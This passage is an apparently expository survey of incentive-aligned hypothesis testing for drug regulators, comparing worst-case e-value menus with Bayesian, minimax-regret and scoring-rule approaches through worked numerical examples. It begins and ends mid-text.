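Even with the right cost, screening works only if null agents that expect to break even stay out. The full menu includes a license of exactly *C* regardless of the data, since the constant 1 is an e-value. All null agents are indifferent between this contract and declining, however bad their drugs are. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas note that paying every participant its costs satisfies the deterrence condition but doesn't limit the share of the payments that goes to null agents. If they all enter, this share can be as large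 as their share of the population.

Some models assume instead that indifferent agents enter, as *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) does. The regulator can still deter null agents by reducing every license by 1%, so that a null agent expects to lose at least $100,000 on a $10 million trial. In the $1 billion market, the company's best contract is then a 0.99% test instead of a 1% test. The reduction lowers the power for a drug of type 2 by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the only effective drugs it keeps out are almost indistinguishable from useless ones.

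A mistake about the null distribution can be more expensive. The contract *C* × exp(2*Z* − 2) is safe if the standard deviation of *Z* is 1. If it is 1.1, the average license for a drug of type 0 rises from $10 million to about $15 million before any cap, so companies with useless drugs will enter. To prevent this, Ramdas proposes offering only contracts that remain e-values for every possible amount of noise.

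The regulator has to assume something about how a drug's effects are distributed. Ramdas proves that if the null hypothesis includes every distribution with an average effect of zero or less, no incentive-aligned contract makes any effective drug profitable. For any drug that helps patients on average, there could be a second drug that gives identical results except in a tiny fraction ε of patients, whom it harms so badly that its average effect is zero. The second drug is null, so its average license can't exceed *C*. In a trial with *n* patients, there is a (1 − ε)^*n* chance that none of them suffers this harm, in which case the two drugs produce the same data. The average license for the helpful drug therefore can't exceed *C*/(1 − ε)^*n*. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that average can't exceed *C* either.

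The regulator can avoid this result by ruling out unlimited harm. If the trial measures something with a known minimum, such as the number of days a patient survives, some contracts are profitable for every drug that raises the average above the null level. The regulator therefore needs some restriction on null drugs but no model of effective ones.

Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover agents that seek risk. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that most companies dislike risk, but their family of utility functions also includes risk-seeking ones. In one example from this family, an agent's utility is the square of its wealth. If it starts with $100 million, it will pay $10 million for a 1% chance of $1 billion, which only breaks even on average. It would also pay for a 0.5% chance, when it expects to lose $5 million. To keep this agent out, the regulator would need a test that passes no more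 than about 0.16% of useless drugs.

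## The worst-case menu compared with the Bayesian solution

Bates and colleagues remark that a principal with a prior over types would solve its design problem by finding a Stackelberg equilibrium of a Bayesian game. Their principal has no prior, so it guards against the worst type distribution. The two approaches are easiest to compare when there are only two types, because the share of nulls, π0, then describes the whole distribution.

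### One example, two principals

Suppose a trial gives a normally distributed result with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for a null agent or 2 for a non-null agent. The trial costs a tenth of what approval is worth, so *C*/*R* = 0.1, and approval is all or nothing. The principal gains 1 from approving a non-null agent and loses 1 from approving a null one.

The worst-case principal uses a test at the 10% level, which is also the contract that every non-null agent would pick from the full menu of e-values. Null agents can only break even, so they stay out. Non-null agents pass 76% of the time, and the principal earns 0.76(1 − π0) per potential agent.

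The Bayesian principal also considers looser tests. At any level α above 10%, null agents enter too, and the average payoff is

(1 − π0) × power(α) − π0 × α.

Lowering the cut-off passes more agents of both types. It pays as long as the results it newly accepts are more likely to come from a non-null agent than from a null one, after allowing for how common each type is. The likelihood ratio at a result *t* is exp(2*t* − 2), and setting it equal to π0/(1 − π0) gives the best cut-off,

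*t* = 1 + ½ ln(π0/(1 − π0)).

If π0 is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.31. The test then has a level of 38% and a power of 95%, and it yields 0.8 × 0.955 − 0.2 × 0.379 = 0.69. The 10% test yields 0.61. A principal that knows π0 therefore earns about an eighth more by letting null agents in and approving 38% of them. A longer menu wouldn't help the principal, because a null agent that enters chooses the contract whose test it is most likely to pass.

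For larger values of π0, the principal may not gain from loosening the test. Moving from 10% to α gains power(α) − 0.764 on each non-null agent and loses α on each null agent. The loss is the full α, rather than just the increase over 10%, because no null agents enter at 10%. The ratio of gain to loss is highest at a level of about 23%, where it is 0.135/0.234, or 0.577. Loosening therefore helps only if π0/(1 − π0) is below 0.577, which means π0 must be below about 0.37. Above that share, the Bayesian principal also uses the 10% test.

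The Bayesian's level jumps from 10% to 23% as π0 falls past this point, and no prior leads to a level in between. In Tetenov's model, a Bayesian regulator always sets a looser test than the deterrent one, because the first null agents to enter are almost harmless. Here every null agent does the same harm, and they all enter at once.

Hossain and colleagues prove in their model that a principal minimising any weighted sum of the two error rates would not set the level below 10% either, whatever its prior. Tightening a test that already keeps out every null agent only causes more agents with good products to fail or stay away. The Bayesian and the worst-case designer can therefore agree that 10% is the strictest level worth considering, and disagree only about whether to use a higher one.

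The Bayesian also needs to know how benefit compares with harm. If an approval brings a benefit *b* or does harm *h*, loosening pays when

(π0/(1 − π0)) × (*h*/*b*) < 0.577.

Bates and colleagues consider a severe disease, for which the benefit is ten times the harm, and a milder one, for which the benefit is four sevenths of the harm. With these ratios, the Bayesian in the example would admit null agents if they made up less than 85% of the population for the severe disease, and less than 25% for the mild one.

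| | Worst-case principal | Bayesian principal |
|---|---|---|
| Must know | The trial's cost, which types are null and how their results are distributed | The same, plus the prize, the type distribution, the ratio of benefit to harm and how non-null results are distributed |
| Maximises | Utility under the worst type distribution | Average utility under its prior |
| Offers | All e-value contracts, which here lead to the 10% test | The 10% test, or one at 23% or more if π0 is below 0.37 |
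| Main weakness | Rejects too many good agents when null agents are rare | Approves too many null agents when they are commoner than it believes |

Mistakes about the trial's cost or the null distribution can harm both principals. The worst-case principal can do without the prize only if it can cap the agent's earnings.

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the principal believes that π0 is 0.2, but it is really 0.9. The 38% test then yields 0.1 × 0.955 − 0.9 × 0.379, or about −0.25, which is worse than approving nothing. The 10% test yields 0.08.

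A principal that is too pessimistic loses less. If it believes π0 is 0.9 when the true share is 0.2, it uses the 10% test and earns 0.61 instead of 0.69. It loses 0.08, compared with 0.32 for the principal that was too optimistic.

A Bayesian would reply that a principal with doubts about π0 should include them in its prior. This is easy here because the payoff of every test is linear in π0, so only the average belief matters. A principal that thinks π0 is 0.2 with probability 80% and 0.9 with probability 20% should act as if it were 0.34. Its best test has a level of 25% and an average payoff of 0.514, compared with 0.504 for the 10% test. If the probability that π0 is 0.9 rises to 25%, the average belief rises to 0.375 and the 10% test is best. Fairly modest doubts are enough to make the Bayesian choose the same test as the worst-case designer.

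Another mistake is to use the right prior but treat the applicants as given. Tetenov stresses in the 2017 slides that a Bayesian regulator has to combine its prior with each agent's decision to enter. In the example, a principal that ignored this decision would use the best cut-off formula for every π0. At π0 = 0.5 it would choose a 16% test, which attracts null agents and yields 0.34 instead of 0.38. At π0 = 0.9 it would choose a 1.8% test to guard against null agents that a 10% test would deter anyway, so it would pass only 46% of non-null agents and earn 0.05 instead of 0.08.

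*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses a Bayesian method to set the significance level that minimises the expected loss from approval decisions, based on data about the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, that level is 27.9% instead of the usual 2.5%. Bates and colleagues object that a later version of this analysis ignores how looser standards would change companies' incentives. The calculation therefore leaves out some of the harm, but 27.9% isn't necessarily too high, since a Bayesian who accounts for these incentives may also choose a loose test for a deadly disease.

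### What partial knowledge is worth

A principal that cannot name π0 may still be sure that it lies below some bound. The principal can then use the Γ-minimax criterion, which considers only the worst prior within that bound. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places this approach, which Herbert Robbins proposed in 1951, between the Bayesian and minimax approaches. The criterion gives the Bayesian answer when the set of allowed priors contains only one, and the minimax answer when it contains every prior.

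Suppose the principal is certain that π0 is at most 0.2. The principal earns less from every test as π0 rises, so the worst case is π0 = 0.2. There the 38% test guarantees 0.69 and the 10% test guarantees 0.61, so the looser test is now better even for a principal that cares only about the worst case. This doesn't contradict Bates and colleagues' theorem, which allows any type distribution, including one with only null agents.

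Without an upper bound on π0, maximin can't separate the 10% test from rejecting everything. An upper bound can separate them, even if it is above 0.37 and so too high to justify a looser test. For example, if π0 is at most 0.5, the 10% test guarantees 0.38, while rejecting everything guarantees 0. A lower bound on π0 doesn't help, because it still allows every agent to be null.

The bound has to cover everyone who might apply under the looser test, and not just the current applicants.

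### Regret

Minimax regret is a compromise for a principal that has no bound but finds maximin too cautious. Regret is measured against the best payoff available to a principal that knows π0. In the example, it is always highest when either none or all of the agents are null. If none are null, the principal should have approved everyone, and its regret is the share of good agents that fail the test. If all are null, its regret is the share it approves.

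| Test | π0 = 0 | π0 = 0.2 | π0 = 0.5 | π0 = 0.9 | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 38% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.29 | −0.25 | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Best test for a known π0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The 16% test has the lowest maximum regret of any single test. Its cut-off is 1, halfway between the two means, so it fails 16% of good agents and passes 16% of null ones. It lets null agents in, and unlike the 10% test, it can leave the principal worse off than approving nothing.

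The 16% level is also one that no Bayesian would choose, and the principal can do better by choosing the test at random. Suppose the principal draws the level before agents decide whether to enter, choosing 10% with probability 0.36 and 23% with probability 0.64. The maximum regret falls from 0.159 to 0.150, and the principal's average payoff is higher than under the 16% test for every π0.

The conflict between regret and deterrence depends on the cost of the trial. If *C*/*R* were 16% or more, the deterrent test would fail no more than 16% of good agents and would still keep null agents out. It would then both minimise the highest regret and maximise the lowest payoff.

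Maximin and minimax regret can still disagree when the principal has partial knowledge of the prior. If π0 is at most 0.2, maximin selects the 38% test, while minimax regret selects a level of about 57%. The regret criterion gives weight to the possibility that there are no null agents, in which case the 38% test fails almost 5% of good agents with no benefit. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) notes that such criteria generally disagree when there are several possible priors. According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), payoff and regret lead to different rules because the best achievable payoff varies across priors.

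A regulator may have practical reasons to care about regret. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions outsiders evaluate in hindsight. This regulator limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information. Regret depends on how the principal values benefit and harm, so a principal that knows neither its utility nor the type distribution can identify the 10% test but not the 16% test.

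### The case for each principal

The main Bayesian objection to maximin is that it ignores likely gains. John Harsanyi made the general argument against John Rawls's theory of justice in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, where he held that the principle leads to absurd decisions. In the testing example, suppose the principal knows that only 1% of agents are null. The best test would earn 0.98, but a principal that still guarded against a population of null agents would use the 10% test, earn 0.76 and turn away almost a quarter of the good agents.

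A fixed 5% test can be better than the menu even in the larger market in Bates and colleagues' comparison, where the menu leads to a stricter 2% test. With their figures for a severe disease and a mean result of 1 for effective drugs, the fixed test is better unless more than about 96% of potential drugs are null. For the milder disease, the threshold is 56%.

Bayesians also deny that a prior has to be an arbitrary opinion. *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026) favours the FDA's description of a prior as information available before the study, and adds that conventional trials already use such information to choose their sample size. This is a good defence of priors about a particular drug, for which there may be laboratory results or earlier trials. But the screening problem requires a prior over all the products that companies might submit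 under a given rule, and evidence about one drug is of little help in forming it.

The worst-case designer has two replies to Harsanyi's objection. If the principal knows that null agents are rare, it can restrict the set of distributions and use a looser test, as in the case where π0 is at most 0.2. If the principal doesn't know this, Tetenov's argument about the plentiful supply of bad ideas applies, and a Bayesian who accepts that argument will also choose the deterrent test.

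The disagreement is therefore about principals that have some evidence that null agents are rare, but no firm bound. Such evidence is easier to find when the pool of agents is closed. A manager who evaluates features built by the company's own engineers can measure π0 by counting the features and inspecting a sample, and refusing to use that information would waste good features. A drug regulator can't count the compounds that companies might take out of storage if the standard fell. It would have to choose π0 with little evidence, and an optimistic error could cause four times as much loss as a pessimistic one.

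### Learning the share of nulls

A principal that faces many agents might start without a prior and learn the type distribution as it goes. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader that knows what each type of follower wants but not how common the types are. The leader plays against new followers each round, then sees either their types or only their actions.

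In both cases, Personnat and colleagues give algorithms whose total regret over *T* rounds grows roughly in proportion to √*T*. Regret is the payoff lost by not playing the best strategy for the true distribution from the start. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

Learning can be much harder if the leader doesn't know what the followers want either. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) prove that if the leader sees only actions, its regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the followers' payoffs. With 32-bit numbers, it can be of the order of 2^64. In their construction, followers respond favourably only to a small set of the leader's strategies, and every strategy outside it produces the same feedback,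 so the leader can do little except try one region after another. If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, they show that it can again keep regret to roughly √*T*.

A regulator that knows the cost, the prize and the distribution of trial results faces something closer to the easier problem, because it can work out how each type will respond to any test. But in these games the leader observes every follower's action, including a decision to decline. A regulator sees only the companies that apply, and Tetenov describes the deterred ones as "completely hidden".

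Suppose 1,000 companies could run a trial each year. Under the 10% test, 800 of them apply if π0 is 0.2, and 100 apply if it is 0.9. The regulator doesn't know how many companies could run a trial, so it can't calculate π0 from the number of applications. All the applicants are non-null in both cases, so it can't infer π0 from their trial results either.

The regulator can learn π0, the share of null agents, by loosening the test. At a level of 11%, null agents enter and the number of applications rises to 1,000. If it rose from 800, π0 is 0.2, and if it rose from 100, π0 is 0.9. In the second case, the regulator approves about 99 null agents during the year of the experiment and gains fewer than two additional good approvals. It could reduce the harm by loosening the test for only a few diseases, but it can't learn about null agents without letting some of them enter.

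The learning algorithms also assume that the type distribution stays the same and that followers respond only to the current round, and both assumptions may fail here. Tetenov suggests in his slides that further improvements may become harder to find as good ideas are put into practice, which would raise π0 over time. Companies might also need more than a year to prepare useless drugs for a looser test. A short experiment would then count only the null agents that were ready to enter, so the regulator would underestimate how many would enter if it made the looser test permanent.

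A regulator that looks only at completed trials could wrongly conclude that loosening its test made it worse at recognising good products. Hossain and colleagues simulate effective products, which succeed more often than a baseline of 50%, though most only slightly. When the regulator loosens the test, some of these marginal products enter trials for the first time and often fail. The failure rate among effective products in trials rises, although the regulator misses fewer effective products overall.

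## Agents who are unsure of their quality or averse to risk (2023 to 2025)

Most of the guarantees so far assume that companies know whether their drugs work, which is the theory's weakest assumption. In practice, even a small chance of success can make a trial worth running. With the $1 billion prize, the 0.5% test keeps out companies that are sure their drugs are useless, and it passes about 46% of effective drugs. But a company that gives its drug a 2% chance of working has a 1.4% chance of approval, worth about $14 million, so it will pay $10 million for the trial. If companies like this judge their chances correctly, about 35% of the drugs they get approved will be useless.

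At the 1% level, a company that is sure its drug doesn't work expects to break even, so a company that sees any chance that its drug works expects to profit from a trial. The same is true of the full menu of e-values. Both designs still keep out companies that are sure their drugs don't work, but the regulator can no longer assume that every drug in a trial is effective.

### What a decision to enter implies

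Let *q* be a company's own probability that its drug is null, as opposed to π0, which describes the whole population. The regulator doesn't know *q*. The regulator approves the drug if its p-value is at most τ, and approval earns the company *R*.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, showed that the regulator can still limit the false discovery rate, which for one company's drug is

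P(null and approved) / P(approved).

The numerator is at most τ, because a null drug passes with a probability of at most τ. The company enters only if *R* × P(approved) is at least *C*, so the denominator is at least *C*/*R*. The false discovery rate is therefore at most

τ*R*/*C*.

With *C* = 10, *R* = 25 and τ = 0.1, no more than 25% of approvals are null on average. A regulator can always meet a 25% target by setting τ to a quarter of *C*/*R*. The regulator needs no prior of its own because it relies on the company's.

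The bound is loose because it allows for a company that is certain to be null, and such a company would not enter. Shi and colleagues correct this by working out how large *q* can be. If the test has power β, the drug passes with probability *q*τ + (1 − *q*)β. This must be at least *C*/*R*, so

*q* ≤ (β − *C*/*R*) / (β − τ).

The false discovery rate rises with *q*, so it is highest for a company at this limit. That company's chance of approval is exactly *C*/*R*, which gives the bound

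(τ*R*/*C*) × (β − *C*/*R*) / (β − τ).

A regulator that doesn't know the power can set β to 1, the least favourable value, and the bound becomes

τ(*R* − *C*) / ((1 − τ)*C*).

In the example, *q* can't exceed 2/3 and the false discovery rate can't exceed about 17%. If the regulator knows that the power is 76%, these limits fall to 55% and 14%. A more powerful trial therefore attracts companies with more doubtful drugs, because a drug that works is more likely to be approved. A larger prize has the same effect.

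The sharper formula helps most when trials are expensive compared with the prize. With a $10 million trial, a $1 billion prize and a test at the 0.5% significance level, it lowers the bound only from 50% to 49.7%.

The regulator learns only an upper limit on *q* from an agent's decision to enter. It can learn more by letting the agent choose among several tests, which Shi and colleagues studied in 2025.

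### Companies that misjudge their chances

These bounds use the company's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a company puts *q* at 0.3, but 90% of drugs like its own are null. With a 10% significance level and 76% power, it expects to earn about 14 from a trial that costs 10, so it enters. More than half of such drugs that are approved are null, well above the 25% bound. The company also loses almost 6 per trial on average.

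Bates and colleagues use this link between errors and losses to prove a second theorem, which makes no assumption about beliefs. Suppose 100 companies each pay 10 for a trial and earn 25 if they succeed. They need 40 approvals to break even as a group. A 10% test passes at most 10 null drugs out of 100 on average, so if the group breaks even, at most a quarter of its approvals are null. The sharper bound comes from counting the effective drugs as well. Even if every effective drug passes, 40 approvals are possible only if at most 67 of the drugs are null. About 6.7 of these pass, or 17% of the 40 approvals.

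Bates and colleagues argue that outsiders can check this condition, because companies with badly wrong beliefs would lose money in proportion to the number of trials they ran. This check is not fully reliable, because investors may finance an unprofitable industry for years. The theorem also assumes that every company has the same cost and reward. Where rewards differ, one very profitable drug can hide losses on many others.

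### How much room the bound leaves

Shi and colleagues test their bound on a population in which 10% of agents are good (*q* = 0.3) and the rest are bad (*q* = 0.8). The cost is again 10 and the reward 25. The trial result is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for null proposals or 1 for the others. Good agents start to enter when the test's level reaches about 0.16, and bad agents when it reaches about 0.32.

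| Level | Who enters | Null share of approvals | Bound with known power | Bound with unknown power | Original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Good agents | 12% | 12% | 29% | 40% |
| 0.30 | Good agents | 16% | 55% | 64% | 75% |
| 0.33 | Everyone | 58% | 67% | 74% | 83% |

The bound with known power is exact when good agents first enter, because they only break even at that point. As the level rises to 0.30, these agents earn more than they need to break even, and the bound allows for more doubtful agents that don't exist in this population. The gap between the bound and the actual value narrows again when the bad agents enter.

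Shi and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the agents. For any level that deters agents sure of failure, some value of *q* makes an agent just willing to enter, and the false discovery rate for such an agent equals the bound. A single population can also come arbitrarily close to the bound at every level on a finite list. Shi and colleagues build one by adding a more doubtful group at each level, large enough to dominate the entrants. In an example with 20 groups, each new group makes up 99% of the entrants at the level where it joins, and the false discovery rate there stays within 0.2 percentage points of the bound.

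The principal should therefore treat the bound as a worst case, not a forecast. Bates and colleagues simulate a population in which 1% of agents have an 80% chance of success and the rest know they are null, with a reward of 100 times the cost. When the significance level is just below 1%, the bound is close to 100%, although only about 3% of approvals are null. At a level of 1%, the null agents enter and the null share of approvals jumps to about 93%. A principal without a prior can't tell which side of such a jump its chosen level is on.

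### A stricter maximin level

Suppose the principal gains *b* from approving a non-null proposal and loses *h* from approving a null one. It gains on average from an agent's approvals if the null share is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). Shi and colleagues prove that a level is maximin optimal exactly when their bound, calculated with the highest possible power, is no larger than this fraction. If that power is close to 1, the condition becomes

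τ ≤ *bC* / (*bR* + *h*(*R* − *C*)).

With *b* = *h*, *C* = 10 and *R* = 25, the level must be at most 0.25. At that level, the most doubtful agent that enters has *q* = 0.8. It wins approval 40% of the time, and half of its approvals are for null proposals, so the principal breaks even. If agents knew their types, any level up to *C*/*R* = 0.4 would be safe. But when agents are unsure, a test at level 0.4 attracts some that are almost certain to be null, and the principal loses on them.

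The principal now also needs to know something about its own utility. The highest safe level in the example falls to 5.7% if harm is ten times benefit and rises to 38% if benefit is ten times harm. A principal that can't put any upper limit on *h*/*b* has to reject everything to be sure of avoiding a loss, whereas with informed agents it could use the 40% test without knowing this ratio.

Tetenov had found that the level *C*/*R* remains maximin optimal for unsure agents under certain conditions. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about harm. In Tetenov's model, the principal's payoff is the effect size that the trial measures, so a drug of type 0 does no harm and worse drugs pass less often. In Shi and colleagues' model, approving any null drug does the same harm, even a borderline one that passes as often as a null drug can.

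Consider a company whose drug has an 80% chance of being type 0 (null) and a 20% chance of being type 2 (effective), facing the 40% test. The drug is approved 51% of the time, so the company enters. The regulator approves a null drug in 32% of trials and an effective one in 19%. With equal weights on these two outcomes, Shi and colleagues' principal loses 0.13 on average. Tetenov's principal loses nothing on the null drug and gains 0.38 on average. If the bad type were −1 instead of 0, approval could harm Tetenov's principal. But a type −1 drug passes only about 10% of the time, so the company's overall chance of approval would fall to 28% and it would stay out.

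The choice between the two models depends on whether the trial measures everything that makes a drug worth approving. If a useless drug is expensive, or keeps patients from taking a better one, it can do serious harm even though its measured effect is zero, so the stricter level is safer. Tetenov's level is reasonable if the measured effect already includes these harms.

### Caution and uncertain rewards

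A company that dislikes risk needs a higher chance of approval before it will enter. Let *U*(*w*) be the value it places on having wealth *w*, and *W* its wealth before the trial. For a fixed reward, Shi and colleagues' entry condition is that the chance of approval must be at least

(*U*(*W*) − *U*(*W* − *C*)) / (*U*(*W* − *C* + *R*) − *U*(*W* − *C*)).

For a risk-neutral company, this is *C*/*R*. For a risk-averse one it is larger, because each extra dollar of reward is worth less than each dollar the company might lose. This larger ratio replaces *C*/*R* in the bounds.

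The table uses Shi and colleagues' utility functions, with a starting wealth of 20 and a cost of 10. The last column assumes a 5% test with power close to 1.

| Reward | Attitude to risk | Chance of approval needed | Highest false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Neutral | 40% | 8% |
| 25 | Slightly averse | 45% | 6% |
| 25 | Highly averse | 51% | 5% |
| 100 | Neutral | 10% | 47% |
| 100 | Slightly averse | 15% | 29% |
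| 100 | Highly averse | 22% | 19% |

Risk aversion lowers the bound, so the principal can use a looser test and still meet the same target. This effect grows with the reward. Raising the reward from 25 to 100 multiplies the bound by six for risk-neutral companies, but by less than four for highly risk-averse ones.

A principal that ignores risk aversion will choose a test that is too strict and may drive good agents away. In the two-group example, a 12% test passes 43% of effective proposals. A risk-neutral agent that is certain of its quality enters because it needs only a 40% chance of passing, but a highly risk-averse agent with the same proposal needs 51% and stays out. If all agents in the example were highly risk-averse, good agents would enter at a level of about 0.24 instead of 0.16, and bad agents at 0.43 instead of 0.32.

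A principal that overestimates agents' risk aversion lets in null proposals. With a reward of 100, a principal that thinks agents are highly risk-averse might set the significance level at 20%. If the agents are risk-neutral, even those sure their proposals are null will run a trial that costs 10, because their expected reward is 20. Assuming risk neutrality is therefore the safe choice for a principal that cares only about false discoveries, provided that agents don't seek risk.

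Rewards may also depend on quality, since an approved drug that doesn't work may sell poorly. Shi and colleagues allow this if effective proposals tend to earn at least as much as null ones and the reward is otherwise unrelated to the trial result. When a null approval earns less, agents who doubt their proposal have less reason to enter, and the bound falls again. If an effective proposal earns 100 and agents are highly risk-averse, cutting the reward for a null approval from 100 to 75 raises the significance level at which agents who are sure their proposal is null start to enter from 22% to 26%. Cutting the reward from 50 to 25 raises that level from 32% to 51%.

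Unpredictable rewards have a similar effect on risk-averse agents. Shi and colleagues compare fixed rewards of 50 for null proposals and 150 for effective ones with random rewards with the same averages. The more the rewards vary, the lower the bound, because a risk-averse agent enters an uncertain market only if it is very confident in its proposal. To use either effect, the principal must know more about the agents and their market than *C* and *R*.

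### Counting the good products that never arrive

None of these bounds counts the effective proposals that a strict test deters or rejects. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, the principal minimises

λ_fp × (share of ineffective products approved) + λ_fn × (share of effective products not approved),

where the two weights express how bad each error is. Each share is a fraction of its own group, so neither is a false discovery rate.

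In this model, companies again know how effective their products are. A product succeeds in each patient with some probability, and it counts as effective if that probability is at least as high as the existing treatment's. The company pays a fixed cost *c*₀ plus *c* per patient, and chooses the number of patients *n* between a minimum and a maximum. If its product is worse than the existing treatment, it chooses the minimum, because a larger trial costs more and is more likely to show that the product is worse. If its product is better, extra patients raise the chance of passing, and the company adds them until the expected gain from another patient no longer covers the cost.

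Hossain and colleagues prove that, in their model, a looser level never makes an effective product less likely to pass, even though the company can respond by choosing a smaller trial. The company pays for each patient, and under a looser level it needs fewer extra patients for each further increase in its chance of passing. It therefore never chooses a trial that gives it a lower chance.

The critical level is the one at which a company with a product exactly as good as the baseline breaks even. In the normal approximation that Hossain and colleagues use, such a product passes with a probability equal to the significance level, whatever the size of the trial. The company would therefore run the smallest trial, and the critical level is

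(*c*₀ + *c* × *n*_min) / *R*.

This critical level is Tetenov's ratio, calculated for the cheapest trial allowed. With a fixed cost of $8 million, at least 100 patients at $20,000 each and a prize of $1 billion, it is 1%. As in the Bayesian example with the 10% test, the best level is never below the critical level. Raising the level further increases false positives and reduces false negatives, so the best level may be close to the critical level when false positives are much worse than false negatives.

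Hossain and colleagues' lower limit holds only when companies know their products well. In that case, tightening the test below the critical level, *C*/*R*, prevents no false approvals. When companies are unsure, some null products enter even below that level, and a stricter test can keep more of them out. This difference in what companies know explains why Shi and colleagues' maximin level is below *C*/*R*.

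To test the model, Hossain and colleagues collected public estimates of costs and revenues for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines. They conclude that the usual 5% level is close to the critical level for a drug with roughly the median revenue in its category. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% test may discourage effective drugs with lower revenues. Drugs that earn far more would need a stricter test, but Hossain and colleagues expect an ineffective drug to lose its market before it earns that much.

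The match with 5% is weak evidence for the model. For cancer drugs, estimated fixed costs run from $150 million to $1 billion and estimated revenues from $1.5 billion to $50 billion. Even before counting the cost per patient, these ranges allow critical levels from 0.3% to 67%. The fixed costs also include research and development, which a company with an abandoned drug has already paid for, so a 5% test might not deter it. Finally, the comparison assumes that a drug must pass only one test at the 5% level, but the FDA usually requires two successful trials. Bates and colleagues estimate that a useless drug would pass both only 0.0625% of the time.

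## Menus that make agents report what they know (2025 to 2026)

An agent that pays for a trial reveals only that it thinks its chance of approval is high enough to justify the cost. A principal that knew each agent's own probability of being null, *q*, could give a looser test to agents whose proposals probably work and a stricter one to agents with serious doubts. But it can't just ask agents for *q*, because every agent prefers a looser test and would claim to be confident.

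Menus of e-values keep null agents out, but companies with excellent drugs and companies with barely effective ones may still choose the same test. To learn more, the principal needs contracts that different agents rank differently.

### Paying for an honest probability

Weather forecasting raised a similar problem. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to its forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting its true belief earns the forecaster the most on average, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who introduced a quadratic rule in 1950.

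Suppose the forecaster reports a probability *r* that it will rain, and *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. One version of Brier's rule pays 1 − (*r* − *x*)². If the forecaster believes the probability is *b*, its average payment is

1 − *b*(1 − *b*) − (*r* − *b*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *r* = *b*. A rule that paid *r* if it rained and 1 − *r* otherwise would fail, because anyone who thought rain more likely than not would report 100%.

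For any fixed report, the forecaster's average payment, plotted against its belief *b*, is a straight line. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) explains Leonard Savage's 1971 result that a rule is proper exactly when these lines all touch a convex curve from below. For the quadratic rule, the curve is 1 − *b*(1 − *b*), and each report corresponds to one of its tangents.

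A regulator sees trial data but never a drug's true quality, which limits what payments can reveal about a company's beliefs. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) considers a company with a belief about the fraction of patients a drug helps. If the regulator tests the drug on one patient, payments can reveal the mean of the company's belief, but nothing else. Testing a second patient also lets the regulator learn the variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to learn the median. An agent's *q* is easier to learn, because it directly determines how likely the agent is to pass a given test.

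### One contract for each belief

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, turn hypothesis tests into scoring rules. Every proposal in their model is either null or effective, and each agent knows only its own *q*. A contract has three parts: a test level τ, a reward *R* for passing and a cost *C* that the agent pays first. If β(τ) is the power at level τ, an agent with prior null probability *q* expects a profit of

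*R* [*q*τ + (1 − *q*)β(τ)] − *C*.

The principal has an ideal level τ_q for each *q*. This might be the loosest level that keeps the agent's false discovery rate below a limit, or the level that minimises a weighted sum of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Either way, more doubtful agents should face stricter tests. The principal wants a separating menu, in which each type strictly prefers the contract designed for it and expects no loss from it.

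On a graph of expected profit against *q*, each contract is a straight line that slopes downwards, because more doubtful agents pass less often. Each agent chooses the contract whose line is highest at its own *q*. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so the agents' best profits form a convex curve, *G*(*q*).

Shi and colleagues prove that the principal can also start from the curve. It can take any strictly convex, decreasing function *G* that isn't negative for the most doubtful type, and offer the tangent at each point *p* as the contract for type *p*. The slope of the tangent determines the reward, and its height determines the cost:

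*R*_p = −*G*′(*p*) / (β(τ_p) − τ_p),

*C*_p = *R*_p [*p*τ_p + (1 − *p*)β(τ_p)] − *G*(*p*).

An agent of type *q* that takes its own contract earns *G*(*q*). If it takes another contract, it earns the value at *q* of a line tangent to *G* at a different point, which is less than *G*(*q*) because *G* is strictly convex. Conversely, every separating menu comes from a function of this kind. The principal chooses the levels for statistical reasons, and the formulas then give rewards and costs that make agents accept them.

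In Shi and colleagues' numerical example, the trial result is normal with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for null proposals or 1 for effective ones. The principal wants a false discovery rate of at most 25% for every agent and admits agents with *q* up to 0.8. An agent with *q* = 0.8 must be tested at a significance level of about 0.004 to meet that limit. At that level, it breaks even with a reward of 100 and a cost of 1.3.

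This base contract would be safe to offer to everyone, but it passes only 5% of effective proposals. An agent with a lower *q* expects to earn about 4.53 × (0.8 − *q*) from it, which is a straight line. Adding a little curvature turns the base contract into a full menu. The table uses

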